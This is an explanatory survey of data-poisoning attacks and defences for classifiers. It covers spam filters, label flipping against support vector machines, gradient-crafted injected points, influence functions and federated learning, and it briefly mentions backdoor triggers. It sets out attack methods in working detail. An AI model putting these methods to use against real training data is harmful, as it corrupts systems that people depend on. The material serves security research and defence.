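# Data poisoning and anomaly-based defences in support vector machines, malware detectors and federated learning

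## How poisoning enters the training of a model

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data from which it learns. Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula reproduces the labels of a set of examples, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "malicious" or "harmless" for a program. Anyone who can change or add to those examples can influence the parameters and therefore the finished model's predictions. Standard learning methods assume that the training data and the data the model later receives come from the same distribution. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) points out that an intelligent adversary may deliberately violate this assumption.

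Poisoning attacks a classifier through its training data, whereas evasion, the better-known attack, alters the input to a classifier that has already been trained. A spam filter that learns from its users is exposed to both. When someone presses "report spam", the message joins the training set with the label spam, and the provider retrains the filter every week or so. A spammer who practises evasion edits the message to get past the current filter, writing "che4p" for "cheap", which works until enough people have reported the misspelling. A poisoner tampers with what the filter learns from. One method is to send junk mail full of ordinary business vocabulary, so that recipients report it and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Another is to open a few hundred accounts and use them to report a competitor's newsletter. Both methods aim to make the filter block legitimate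 mail from other senders.

Outsiders can often add data to a model's training set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how data sets scraped from the web include whatever anonymous people have posted, and how chatbots and spam filters accept samples directly from the public. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists three real cases, all involving systems that kept learning after release. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious mail would pass. Someone also submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. NIST still considers poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker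 needs some control over training.

### Kinds of attack and attacker

Label flipping changes the labels of training examples but not their features, which are the measured properties of each example. The false reports about the newsletter are an example of label flipping. An injected point is a training example that the attacker adds, with features chosen to do damage. The junk mail full of business vocabulary is an injected point, and its label is correct. A well-informed attacker can compute the most harmful features by following the gradient of the victim's error. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set, or of the participants in federated learning, that the attacker controls.

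*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim. An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy in general. A targeted attack aims to change the output on chosen inputs and little else. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the wrong output appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels; the classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's class. NIST notes that ordinary monitoring of accuracy usually reveals an indiscriminate attack, though only after the defender has trained the bad model. A targeted attack, including a backdoor, can leave accuracy on clean test data almost unchanged.

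Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the model. An attacker between these extremes can collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, and craft poison against the surrogate in the hope that it also works on the target. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumes that the attacker has the victim's own training data, which it acknowledges is generally unrealistic but justifies as a worst-case analysis. For a defence, the most important attacker is the adaptive one, who knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it.

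### From a question in 2006 to the spam filter attacks of 2008

In early theoretical work on malicious errors, Kearns and Li proved that a learner that must keep its error below ε can in general tolerate an attacker only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training points. For an error of 5%, that limit is about 4.8%. The security community took up the subject in 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed fake traffic to Polygraph, a program that generates signatures of computer worms. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, published the same year by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, is the source of much of the later vocabulary. It separates attacks that influence training from attacks that only probe the finished model, and targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones. It also distinguishes attacks that let intrusions through from attacks that cause so many errors that the operator switches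 the system off.

Barreno and colleagues worked out one attack exactly, and its victim was an anomaly detector. The detector draws a sphere of fixed radius R around the mean of its training data, calls everything outside abnormal, and retrains on whatever it has accepted as normal. The attacker wants the sphere to cover a point that now lies outside. The best strategy is to place each new point just on the boundary, in the direction of the goal, where the detector still accepts it. If the mean rests on n points, one such addition moves it by R/(n + 1). The steps shrink as the points pile up, and their sum grows only logarithmically, so that moving the sphere by D radii from a start of N honest points takes at least

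N(e^D − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 honest points, a shift of one radius costs about 1,700 attack points and a shift of three radii about 19,000. The calculation is generous to the attacker, who supplies all the new data. It is also generous to the defender, since the detector never forgets an old point. But no single attack point ever looks abnormal, and that difficulty has stayed with anomaly-based defences.

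Two years later, much of the same group attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008). SpamBayes gives each word a raw score between 0 and 1, calculated as s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam in the training set that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that does. The filter then combines the scores of the most informative words in a message to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure. The attackers could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the victim always labelled their messages as spam when training the filter.

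A dictionary attack on a spam filter is indiscriminate because each message contains a whole dictionary. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and a harmless word occurs in 50 of the legitimate messages and 5 of the spam. Its raw spam score is 0.09. After 101 dictionary messages labelled as spam are added, the score is 0.68, and every other word in the dictionary is affected in the same way. In the experiments, a list of the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups did more harm than a standard English dictionary, because it included slang and common misspellings. When the attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack is somewhat easier to detect than this low rate suggests. At 2%, the Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training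 set, so anyone who measured the length of messages would have noticed them.

The focused attack targets particular emails. For example, a dishonest contractor who wants a rival's bid to go to the spam folder might send spam containing the names and products that the bid will probably mention. With 300 such emails and a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words could change the classification of 60% of the targets.

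Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains small filters with and without a candidate message, compares their errors on 50 other messages, and drops the candidate if it adds too many errors. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold caught all the attack mail and dropped nothing else. The defence failed against focused attacks because they target one future message, which is not among the 50. The comparison also requires trusted data, meaning examples that the defender knows to be clean, or at least a pool that contains little poison.

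### What a filter catches and what it throws away

A clean gap rarely separates poison from honest data, so most defences have to be judged on both the poison they miss and the honest data they remove. An outlier filter scores training examples for abnormality and removes the highest-scoring ones. Its true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false alarm rate is the share of honest examples it removes. For example, a filter might have a true positive rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% on a training set of 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned.

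| | Poisoned | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Kept | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The filter has done well by both measures, and yet 85% of what it removed was honest. With p for the poisoning rate, T for the true positive rate and F for the false alarm rate, the poisoned share of the removed examples is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

When the poisoned share p is small, honest examples are so numerous that even a low false alarm rate F makes the filter remove more honest examples than poisoned ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would still remove 99 honest examples along with the 90 poisoned ones. If 20% of the training set were poisoned, about four in five of the examples removed by the original filter would be poisoned.

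*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that when intrusions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a small computer network logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions, and a detector catches every intrusion. If it also raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two in three of its alarms are correct, but at one in 1,000 only about 2% are, and the operator stops reacting to them. When an outlier filter screens training data, its false alarms instead remove honest examples. Losing 5% of these at random would rarely matter much, but the filter removes the unusual ones, which may be the only examples of a rare kind of program or a small group of users.

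### Federated averaging

In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains on its own data and a central server maintains the shared model, so there is no central training set for a filter to clean. McMahan, Moore and colleagues developed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but too private to upload.

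One round of their algorithm, federated averaging, begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters w. Each chosen client k starts from w and makes a fixed number of passes over its own nₖ examples, changing the parameters in small steps that reduce the error on them. It sends the result wₖ, its update, back to the server. The server then forms the new global model as a weighted average,

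w_new = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ,

where n is the number of examples that the participating clients hold together, and the next round starts from there. Any formula that combines the updates in this way is an aggregation rule. *FastSecAgg (2020)* has a common variant in which clients send only the change, Δwₖ = wₖ − w, and the server adds the plain average of the changes to w.

Averaging the parameters of several models does not necessarily produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks, each trained on its own 600 images of handwritten digits. The averaged model was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging starts all clients from the same parameters in every round.

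Federated learning is designed to keep data on the clients' devices, so the server cannot inspect them. Often it should not inspect individual updates either, because they can reveal private data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. Such a model commonly has parameters tied to individual words, and a user's update changes only those for words the user has typed, so it reveals which words they were. The paper's remedy is secure aggregation. In its simplest form, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, a vector that one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks cancel when the updates are summed, so the server learns only the sum. Goldblum and colleagues note that this also makes it impossible to screen individual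 updates for corruption. A defence that compares clients with one another therefore has to give up some of this privacy or find a way to compute on masked values.

A dishonest client can train on poisoned data or, in model poisoning, alter its update directly. The server has no simple standard for judging whether an update is abnormal, because honest clients also differ from one another. One person's messages do not represent the population's, and some people type far more than others. Such uneven client data is called non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues designed their algorithm to handle it, but excluded clients that send corrupted updates from the scope of their work.

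### The support vector machine

Much of the early work on poisoning used support vector machines because one can trace the influence of each training example almost by hand. A linear support vector machine computes f(x) = w·x + b for an example with features x, and predicts the label +1 if f(x) is positive and −1 if it is negative. The points where f(x) = 0 form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. Many boundaries may separate the two classes, and training selects the one with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, because a wide margin generally means fewer errors on new data.

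Real classes overlap, so the machine tolerates violations at a price. The price for an example with true label y is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). An example with label +1 and f(x) = 2 costs nothing. At f(x) = 0.3 it costs 0.7, although the prediction is right, because the example lies inside the margin. At f(x) = −3 it costs 4. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The edge of the margin lies at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the first term favours a wide margin. The penalty C sets how much weight violations have relative to that term.

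The solution has the form w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where each training example has a dual weight αᵢ between 0 and C. Examples on the correct side and beyond the margin have weight 0, so deleting one would not change the solution. Examples exactly on the margin generally have a weight between 0 and C, and those that violate the margin have the full weight C, as Biggio and colleagues set out. The weights also satisfy Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0, so the two classes have equal total weight.

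A kernel is a function that replaces the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ and equals an inner product in some richer space of features. The support vector machine then finds a flat boundary in that space without computing the richer features. The boundary may be curved in the original space.

In a linear support vector machine, the upper limit C on αᵢ also limits the direct influence of a poisoned example, which contributes a term no longer than C‖xᵢ‖ to w, whatever its label. To contribute more, an attacker has to control more examples or find some with large features. A poisoned example also affects w indirectly, because when it takes weight C, the weights of other examples have to change until the two classes have equal total weight again.

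## How flipped labels move a support vector machine

A flipped label puts a training example on the wrong side of the boundary. Suppose an example has label +1 and f(x) = 2, so its hinge loss is zero. If an attacker changes the label to −1, the loss rises to 3. Unless training moves the boundary past the example, it violates the margin and gets the maximum weight C, which makes it an error support vector. With a linear kernel, it then contributes −Cx to w, where before it contributed nothing, so its effect on w is larger when its features are larger.

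### One flip near the margin and one far from it

Suppose we train a linear support vector machine with C = 0.1 on nine examples with two features each. Four positive examples lie at (2, 1), four negative ones at (−2, 1), and a fifth positive example lies far out at (8, 4). With clean labels, training gives f(x) = 0.5x₁. The eight clustered examples lie on the margin, and the far one has weight 0.

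If the attacker flips one of the examples at (2, 1), that example gets weight 0.1 and adds −(0.2, 0.1) to w. The combined weight of the three positive examples left at that point rises to 0.225, still below their joint cap of 0.3. These three and the negative examples together cancel the flip exactly, so the boundary does not move.

If the attacker flips the example at (8, 4) instead, that example adds −(0.8, 0.4) to w, four times as much. The other eight examples can restore the first component of w but not the second. Their second feature is always 1, and because the two classes must have equal total weight, the positive examples can outweigh the unflipped negative ones by only 0.1. This restores 0.1 of the 0.4 lost from the second component, and the boundary turns by about 31 degrees.

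| Training labels | f(x) | Boundary | f at (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5x₁ | x₁ = 0 | 0.5 |
| One flip at (2, 1) | 0.5x₁ | x₁ = 0 | 0.5 |
| One flip at (8, 4) | 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.3 | x₂ = 1 + 1.67x₁ | −0.4 |

After the far flip, the machine still classifies all eight clustered examples correctly, but it now mislabels a new positive example at (1, 4).

A bounded kernel, usually the radial basis function (RBF) kernel k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), limits this pull. Since k(x, x) = 1, all examples have length 1 in the richer feature space, and none contributes more than C. The influence also fades with distance. In the linear case, the flipped example at (8, 4) directly lowers f at (2, 1) by 0.1 × 20 = 2. With an RBF kernel and γ = 0.5, it lowers f there by less than a billionth, though it can still bend the boundary nearby.

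### Random flips

Random label flips do moderate damage. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained a linear support vector machine on 8,000 images and gave a randomly chosen share of them a random wrong label. On handwritten digits, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 79.1%. On pictures of clothing, it lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.7%, and flipping just 5% caused most of that loss.

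There is a simple reason why a learner can survive a good deal of random noise, which Angluin and Laird gave in 1988 and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out. Let each of two possible labels flip with probability η, and let R be the true error of some classifier. The classifier disagrees with a noisy label either when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label has flipped. The rate of disagreement is therefore

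(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

As long as the noise rate η is below one half, a classifier's expected rate of disagreement with the noisy labels grows with its true error R, so the classifier that best fits the noisy labels is, on average, also the best on clean ones. With 20% noise, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 15% disagree with the labels 23% and 29% of the time. Noise shrinks the gap between them from ten points to six, so the learner needs more data to detect it. Diochnos proves a bound in which the number of examples grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 times as many as with clean labels at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

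The theorem applies to a learner that minimises the number of errors. A support vector machine instead minimises the hinge loss, under which one badly misplaced example can count as much as several slight errors, so the guarantee does not apply directly.

### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who picks the flips can do much more. Let y be the true labels, z the labels after the attack, and f_z the machine that results from training on z. The attacker wants to

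maximise the error of f_z on correctly labelled data, with at most L labels in z different from y.

The problem has two levels, because the error depends on f_z, which is itself the solution of a training problem. Flips also interact, so an attacker cannot rank the examples once and flip the top L. In principle, every combination needs its own training run. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried an exhaustive search for 20 flips among 300 examples, which has over 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an exact method that stays fast as the training set grows, and attackers have to use heuristics.

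Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, proposed the first of these for support vector machines. Their method generates many candidate sets of flips and keeps the one that raises the test error most. It favours examples that the clean machine classifies with confidence. These have weight 0, so flipping them creates new error support vectors. Examples near the boundary already have weight, so flipping them changes the solution less. The method also draws a random hyperplane for each candidate set and favours examples that this hyperplane classifies correctly, so that flips in the two classes push the boundary in a consistent direction instead of cancelling each other.

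Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's algorithm, ALFA, searches for labels that the original machine fits badly but a retrained machine would fit well. It alternates between training a support vector machine on the current labels and choosing new flips with that machine held fixed. To choose them, it calculates how much flipping each example's label would lower the new machine's loss relative to the original machine's, and selects the flips with the largest reductions. ALFA allows partial flips during the search to avoid having to search through combinations of flips, then flips the L labels with the highest values at the end. It usually converges within ten rounds and takes about three seconds for 300 examples.

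The 2012 experiments used ten public data sets. The test sets were balanced, so an error of 50% is no better than guessing. For three of the data sets, the table gives the share of 200 training labels that each strategy had to flip to reach 50% error. The "nearest" strategy first flips the labels of examples closest to the boundary, and "furthest" starts with those farthest from it.

| Kernel | Data set | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
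|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | acoustic | 41.5% | 77.4% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Linear | seismic | 40.7% | 71.3% | 28.3% | 28.7% |
| Linear | dna | 42.5% | 51.6% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| RBF | acoustic | 16.3% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| RBF | seismic | 24.0% | 64.4% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| RBF | dna | 40.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

Flipping the nearest examples is worse for the attacker than flipping at random, as the small example above suggests. Against a linear kernel, the crude strategy of flipping the farthest examples does about as well as ALFA. Against an RBF kernel, ALFA needs far fewer flips than that strategy, because distant examples no longer affect the whole boundary.

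These percentages probably overstate the danger to larger systems, because the training sets were tiny and the penalty C was the same for every data set. On the acoustic data with an RBF kernel, the share of labels that ALFA needed to flip rose from 2.9% with 100 training examples to 7.8% with 300.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, repeated the comparison on five data sets, with settings tuned to each, and added two heuristics. They also revised the 2011 method to select the flips that rotate w through the largest angle. The first heuristic lets labels take intermediate values, follows the gradient of the error with respect to them, and flips the labels that move most. The second, correlated clusters, starts from single flips and builds sets by repeatedly adding the flip from a random sample that raises the error most.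 It was the strongest attack overall but by far the slowest, because it retrains the machine for every candidate. With 20% of the labels flipped, these attacks and ALFA brought the error close to 50%, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips barely reached 30%.

The same work found that a bounded kernel did not protect a support vector machine against chosen label flips, although earlier theory had supported the idea that it should make the machine more robust. On a two-dimensional pattern with a curved boundary, 20 flips among 200 examples raised the error of a machine with an RBF kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%. Xiao and colleagues explain that a bounded kernel protects against extreme feature values, which an attacker who can only change labels cannot create. They add that a flexible boundary may be easier to bend than a straight one.

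All these attackers know the whole training set and the learning algorithm, and every label is equally hard for them to flip. A real attacker would usually know less, so the results describe a worst case. Training methods designed for random noise offer limited protection, since ALFA also greatly damaged a noise-tolerant support vector machine. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* instead proposes a method that spreads the weight over more support vectors, and reports a significant improvement on malware data.

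### How much corruption any learner can tolerate

The Kearns and Li limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies to every learning algorithm that must keep its error below ε for any distribution of the data, even if the failures described so far are peculiar to support vector machines. Diochnos's version of the proof needs only two possible inputs.

1. Call the inputs u and v, and suppose that u makes up 1 − ε of the honest data and v the remaining ε. Two rules are possible. They agree on u and disagree on v.
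2. A learner that gets v wrong has an error of at least ε, so it has to find out the correct label of v.
3. The attacker controls a share η of the training examples and turns each of them into v with the wrong label.
4. The learner then receives v with the correct label at rate (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label at rate η. The two rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε).
5. At that point the training data look the same whichever rule is true. More data cannot help, because it arrives in the same proportions.

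For an error of 5% and 10,000 training examples, the attacker controls about 476. Of the 9,524 honest examples, 5% are copies of v, which is also about 476.

The attacker in this proof replaces whole examples and can produce as many copies of the rare input v as it needs, which label flipping does not allow. If the attacker can change only the labels of randomly chosen examples, then on average at most a share η of the copies of v will have the wrong label, and the correct label keeps its majority as long as η is below one half. Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan that generalises this. For a finite set of candidate classifiers that includes the true rule, minimising errors works at any such noise rate below one half, with the same bound on the number of examples as for random noise. The theorem holds even if the attacker leaves some of these labels correct, because each correct label reduces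 the true rule's disagreements with the data by one and any rival's by at most one.

The theorem no longer applies once the attacker can choose which labels to flip. Diochnos distinguishes noise, where the examples that the attacker may corrupt are chosen at random, from poisoning, where the attacker chooses them within a budget. He constructs a case in which each classifier assigns one label to each of many groups of inputs, so a learner that minimises training error gives each group its majority label. The attacker selects groups that together make up a share ε of the data and flips just over half the labels in each, so a budget only slightly above ε/2 is enough to make error minimisation fail. With 10,000 examples and ε = 5%, a little over 250 flips make the learner get all the selected groups wrong, although about 97.5% of the training labels are correct.

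Sloan's theorem and this example explain why the same flip rate can be harmless or ruinous. Random flips are spread thinly, so correct labels remain the majority everywhere, but an attacker who chooses which labels to flip needs a majority only where they want the model to fail.

Some noise models lie between the two. In Massart noise, the probability of a flip varies from one input to another but never exceeds a bound below one half, as when labellers make more mistakes on difficult cases. Diakonikolas and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for learning linear classifiers under Massart noise. It guarantees that the error measured against the noisy labels will barely exceed the highest flip probability, which is weaker than guaranteeing low error on clean labels.

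### How few flips change one decision

An attacker can also flip labels to change a single prediction, such as the decision on their own loan application, without trying to make the model worse in general. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a training set's robustness for such an input as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the input the attacker's desired output. In one case, changing two training labels was enough to let a linear classifier classify a handwritten 0 as a 4.

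Finding this number exactly is also intractable in general. Gupta and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so they compute upper and lower limits instead. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the target input with the desired label to the training set, train a linear classifier, and count the original labels that it gets wrong. Changing those labels would make the classifier fit perfectly. For the lower limit, they split the training set into small parts, solve the problem exactly for each part, and add up the results. The sum cannot exceed the true number, because a single classifier for the whole set makes at least the minimum number of errors on each part.

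Across 15 data sets, the average upper limit ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for handwritten digits, to 31%, for loan applications. Because the definition requires a perfect fit, the limit also includes labels that a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack. These may account for much of the 31%.

The low figures can mislead in the other direction, because the victim's training may not find a suitable classifier even if one exists. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels and retrained, the digit classifier gave the desired answer for only 17% of the targets. The rate was 33% on census data, where the attack changed about 3% of the labels, and 99% on film reviews represented by word counts, where it changed about 25%.

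The lower limit is more useful to a defender because no attack with fewer flips can succeed against a linear classifier that fits its training labels perfectly. At present, it is often too low to be reassuring. On the census data, with about 80,000 training examples, the lower limit averaged 87 labels and the upper limit 2,542. The lower limit was more than 500 labels for 5% of the test inputs, but zero for about 85%.

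## How damaging training points are computed

An attacker who injects a training example can choose both its features and its label, while one who flips labels has to use features already in the training set. Many features vary continuously, so the attacker can start from an ordinary example and make it more damaging in small steps. This requires calculating which direction of change increases the damage.

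### Two nested problems

Let x_c be the features of the injected point and y_c its label. The attacker fixes the label in advance and measures the damage on a validation set, a collection of correctly labelled examples that resembles the victim's data. The best features solve

maximise L_val(w\*) over x_c, where w\* minimises L_train(w) on the training set with (x_c, y_c) added.

As with chosen label flips, the problem has two levels, with the victim's training as the inner problem and the attacker's choice as the outer one. Cinà and colleagues point out that their objectives conflict, because the inner problem minimises a loss and the outer problem maximises a loss on data from the same distribution. The features x_c affect the validation loss only through the trained parameters w\*. For an image with hundreds of pixels, retraining to test each candidate is far too slow, so the attacker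 needs the gradient of the validation loss with respect to x_c.

An attacker with several points can optimise them one at a time, in batches or all together. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) lists these options and adds constraints that make the points harder to detect.

### How a support vector machine responds to a small move

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov derived this gradient for support vector machines in 2012, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They used the total hinge loss as the validation loss. The derivation relies on three groups of training examples. Examples beyond the margin have weight 0, those that violate it have weight C, and those exactly on it are the margin support vectors.

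Suppose the injected point violates the margin, so its weight is C, and the attacker moves it by a tiny amount. As long as no example changes group, the weights of 0 and C stay the same. Only b and the weights of the margin support vectors can change. They have to change so that every margin support vector stays on the margin and the two classes keep equal total weight. With d for a small change and k for the kernel, these conditions are

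Σ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) dαⱼ + db + C y_c dk(xᵢ, x_c) = 0 for every margin support vector i,

Σ yⱼ dαⱼ = 0,

where both sums run over the margin support vectors. If there are s of them, this makes s + 1 linear equations for s + 1 unknowns, and solving them gives the changes in α and b. The coefficients of the unknowns do not depend on x_c, so the attacker can invert one matrix and reuse it for every feature.

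The output at a validation example xₖ then changes by

df(xₖ) = C y_c dk(xₖ, x_c) + Σ yⱼ k(xₖ, xⱼ) dαⱼ + db.

The first term is the direct effect of moving the injected point. The other two come from the adjustment of the honest examples. A validation example with positive hinge loss adds −yₖ df(xₖ) to the change in the validation loss. Summing these contributions for a small move along each feature gives the gradient.

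Both effects appear in a linear support vector machine with C = 0.1, trained on ten positive examples at (2, 0) and ten negative ones at (−2, 0). Training gives f(x) = 0.5x₁. The attacker adds a point at (2, 0) with label −1 to raise the loss on a positive validation example at (1, 3).

- Moving the injected point one unit to the right directly lowers the first component of w by 0.1. The honest examples gain just enough weight to restore it, so f does not change.
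- Moving it one unit up lowers the second component of w by 0.1. The honest examples all have a second feature of 0, so they cannot restore it. The loss at (1, 3) rises by 0.3.

The gradient therefore points straight up. With the injected point at (2, 3), the machine computes f(x) = 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂ and misclassifies the validation example, although it still classifies all twenty clean training examples correctly.

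### Small steps, kernels and a limit on distance

The full attack starts by copying an example from the class under attack and flipping its label. It then repeatedly computes the gradient, moves the point a short fixed distance along it, and retrains the model. It stops when the validation loss barely rises any more.

The steps are short because the gradient is valid only while every example stays in its group. In the small example, the injected point reaches the negative class's margin at a height of about 4.5. Above that, its weight falls below C and its effect shrinks, so a jump from height 4 to height 6 would weaken the attack even though the gradient at height 4 pointed upwards. Many optimisers test several lengths for each step, but here every test would require retraining, which is slow for long steps. After a short step, an incremental algorithm can update the previous solution quickly.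 The starting point also matters, because if the injected point ends up beyond its own margin, its weight is 0, the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls.

The features x_c enter the gradient only through kernel values, so the same method works for any differentiable kernel. For a linear kernel, the derivative of k(xᵢ, x_c) with respect to x_c is xᵢ. For the RBF kernel, it is 2γ k(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c), which approaches zero as the two points move far apart. Because the gradient is taken with respect to x_c, the attacker can move the point in the original features, such as pixels. Earlier attacks on nonlinear kernels produced a point in the kernel's feature space, which the attacker had no practical way to turn into real data.

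With a linear kernel, the damage can grow without limit as the injected point moves farther away, so the attacker has to limit the distance. In the small example, a point at (30, 12) lowers the second component of w by 1.2, nearly three times the most any point directly above (2, 0) can achieve. When Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tried the attack on two overlapping clouds of points, they confined the injected point to a square. It ended up in a corner with the linear kernel and at a good local maximum with the RBF kernel.

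### One image among a hundred

In their main experiment, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained linear support vector machines with C = 1 to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0 in MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set 500. In the runs they show, a single injected image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack began by flipping the image's label, but the error was much lower at that stage, so most of the damage came from changing the pixels. The changes are partly visible. The foot of the mislabelled 7 straightens to resemble a 1, and the lower part of the 9 becomes rounder, like an 8.

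One image was only about 1% of the training set, but we can infer little about larger systems from its effect. With C fixed, an example's maximum weight is the same in a set of 100 as in a set of 10,000, but the larger set has far more clean examples to offset it. The single-image results also come from individual runs. When Biggio, Nelson and Laskov injected more images and averaged over many random training sets, the error grew steadily with the poisoning rate but varied a lot between sets. They attribute this variation to the small samples.

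Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticise tests on such small subsets of MNIST. In their test on the digits 1 and 7, the most effective of several newer attacks raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 1.2% to only 3.6% by injecting three points for every 100 clean ones.

The 2012 attack also assumes that the attacker decides the label of the injected point. A spammer can send any message but cannot make the recipient label it as legitimate. The attack produces feature values, which the attacker still has to turn into a real object. This is easy for an image but much harder for an email or a program.

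### Influence functions

The same approach works for any smooth training loss with a single minimum. At the minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero, and it has to stay zero when a training example changes. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the resulting formula from robust statistics and made it practical for larger models. If θ stands for the parameters and an attacker moves the features of one of n training examples z by a small amount δ, the loss on a test example changes by approximately

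−(1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ₓ∇_θ L(z)] δ.

The last factor, [∇ₓ∇_θ L(z)] δ, is the change in the example's own gradient. The matrix H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss rises when the parameters move in each direction. An example has more influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction in which the rest of the training data barely vary, because moving that way raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. This also explains the small example above, where all the honest points had the same second feature.

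The Hessian is hard to invert because of its size. A network with 450,000 parameters has a Hessian of about 200 billion entries, and inversion time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang use a series of Hessian-vector products to get a good approximation to H⁻¹∇L(z_test) without constructing the full matrix. Each product uses the Hessian of one example's loss and takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient. The attacker computes H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once for each test example and reuses it for every training example.

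To check the approximation, Koh and Liang predicted how removing one training image would change the loss on a misclassified digit. They then removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and retrained the model. For logistic regression, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. The formula assumes a small change, but a poisoning attack often alters many examples at once. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) notes that the approximation can be inaccurate for a group of examples and adds a second-order correction that improves it for linear models.

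### Running the training backwards

Both methods assume that training has reached the exact minimum. Neural networks rarely get there, because their operators stop training early and the loss has many local minima. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoid this assumption by differentiating the training procedure itself. They replace the inner problem with a fixed number T of gradient steps,

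w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L_train(w_t),

where η is the step size. Each step depends on the injected point, so the final parameters do too. The attacker starts from the gradient of the validation loss at the final parameters and works back through the steps, adding up how much the injected point contributed to each. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory for a large network, so the method reconstructs them on the way back by undoing one step at a time. The cost grows in proportion to T, and a short training run is enough. The experiments used between 60 and 200 steps.

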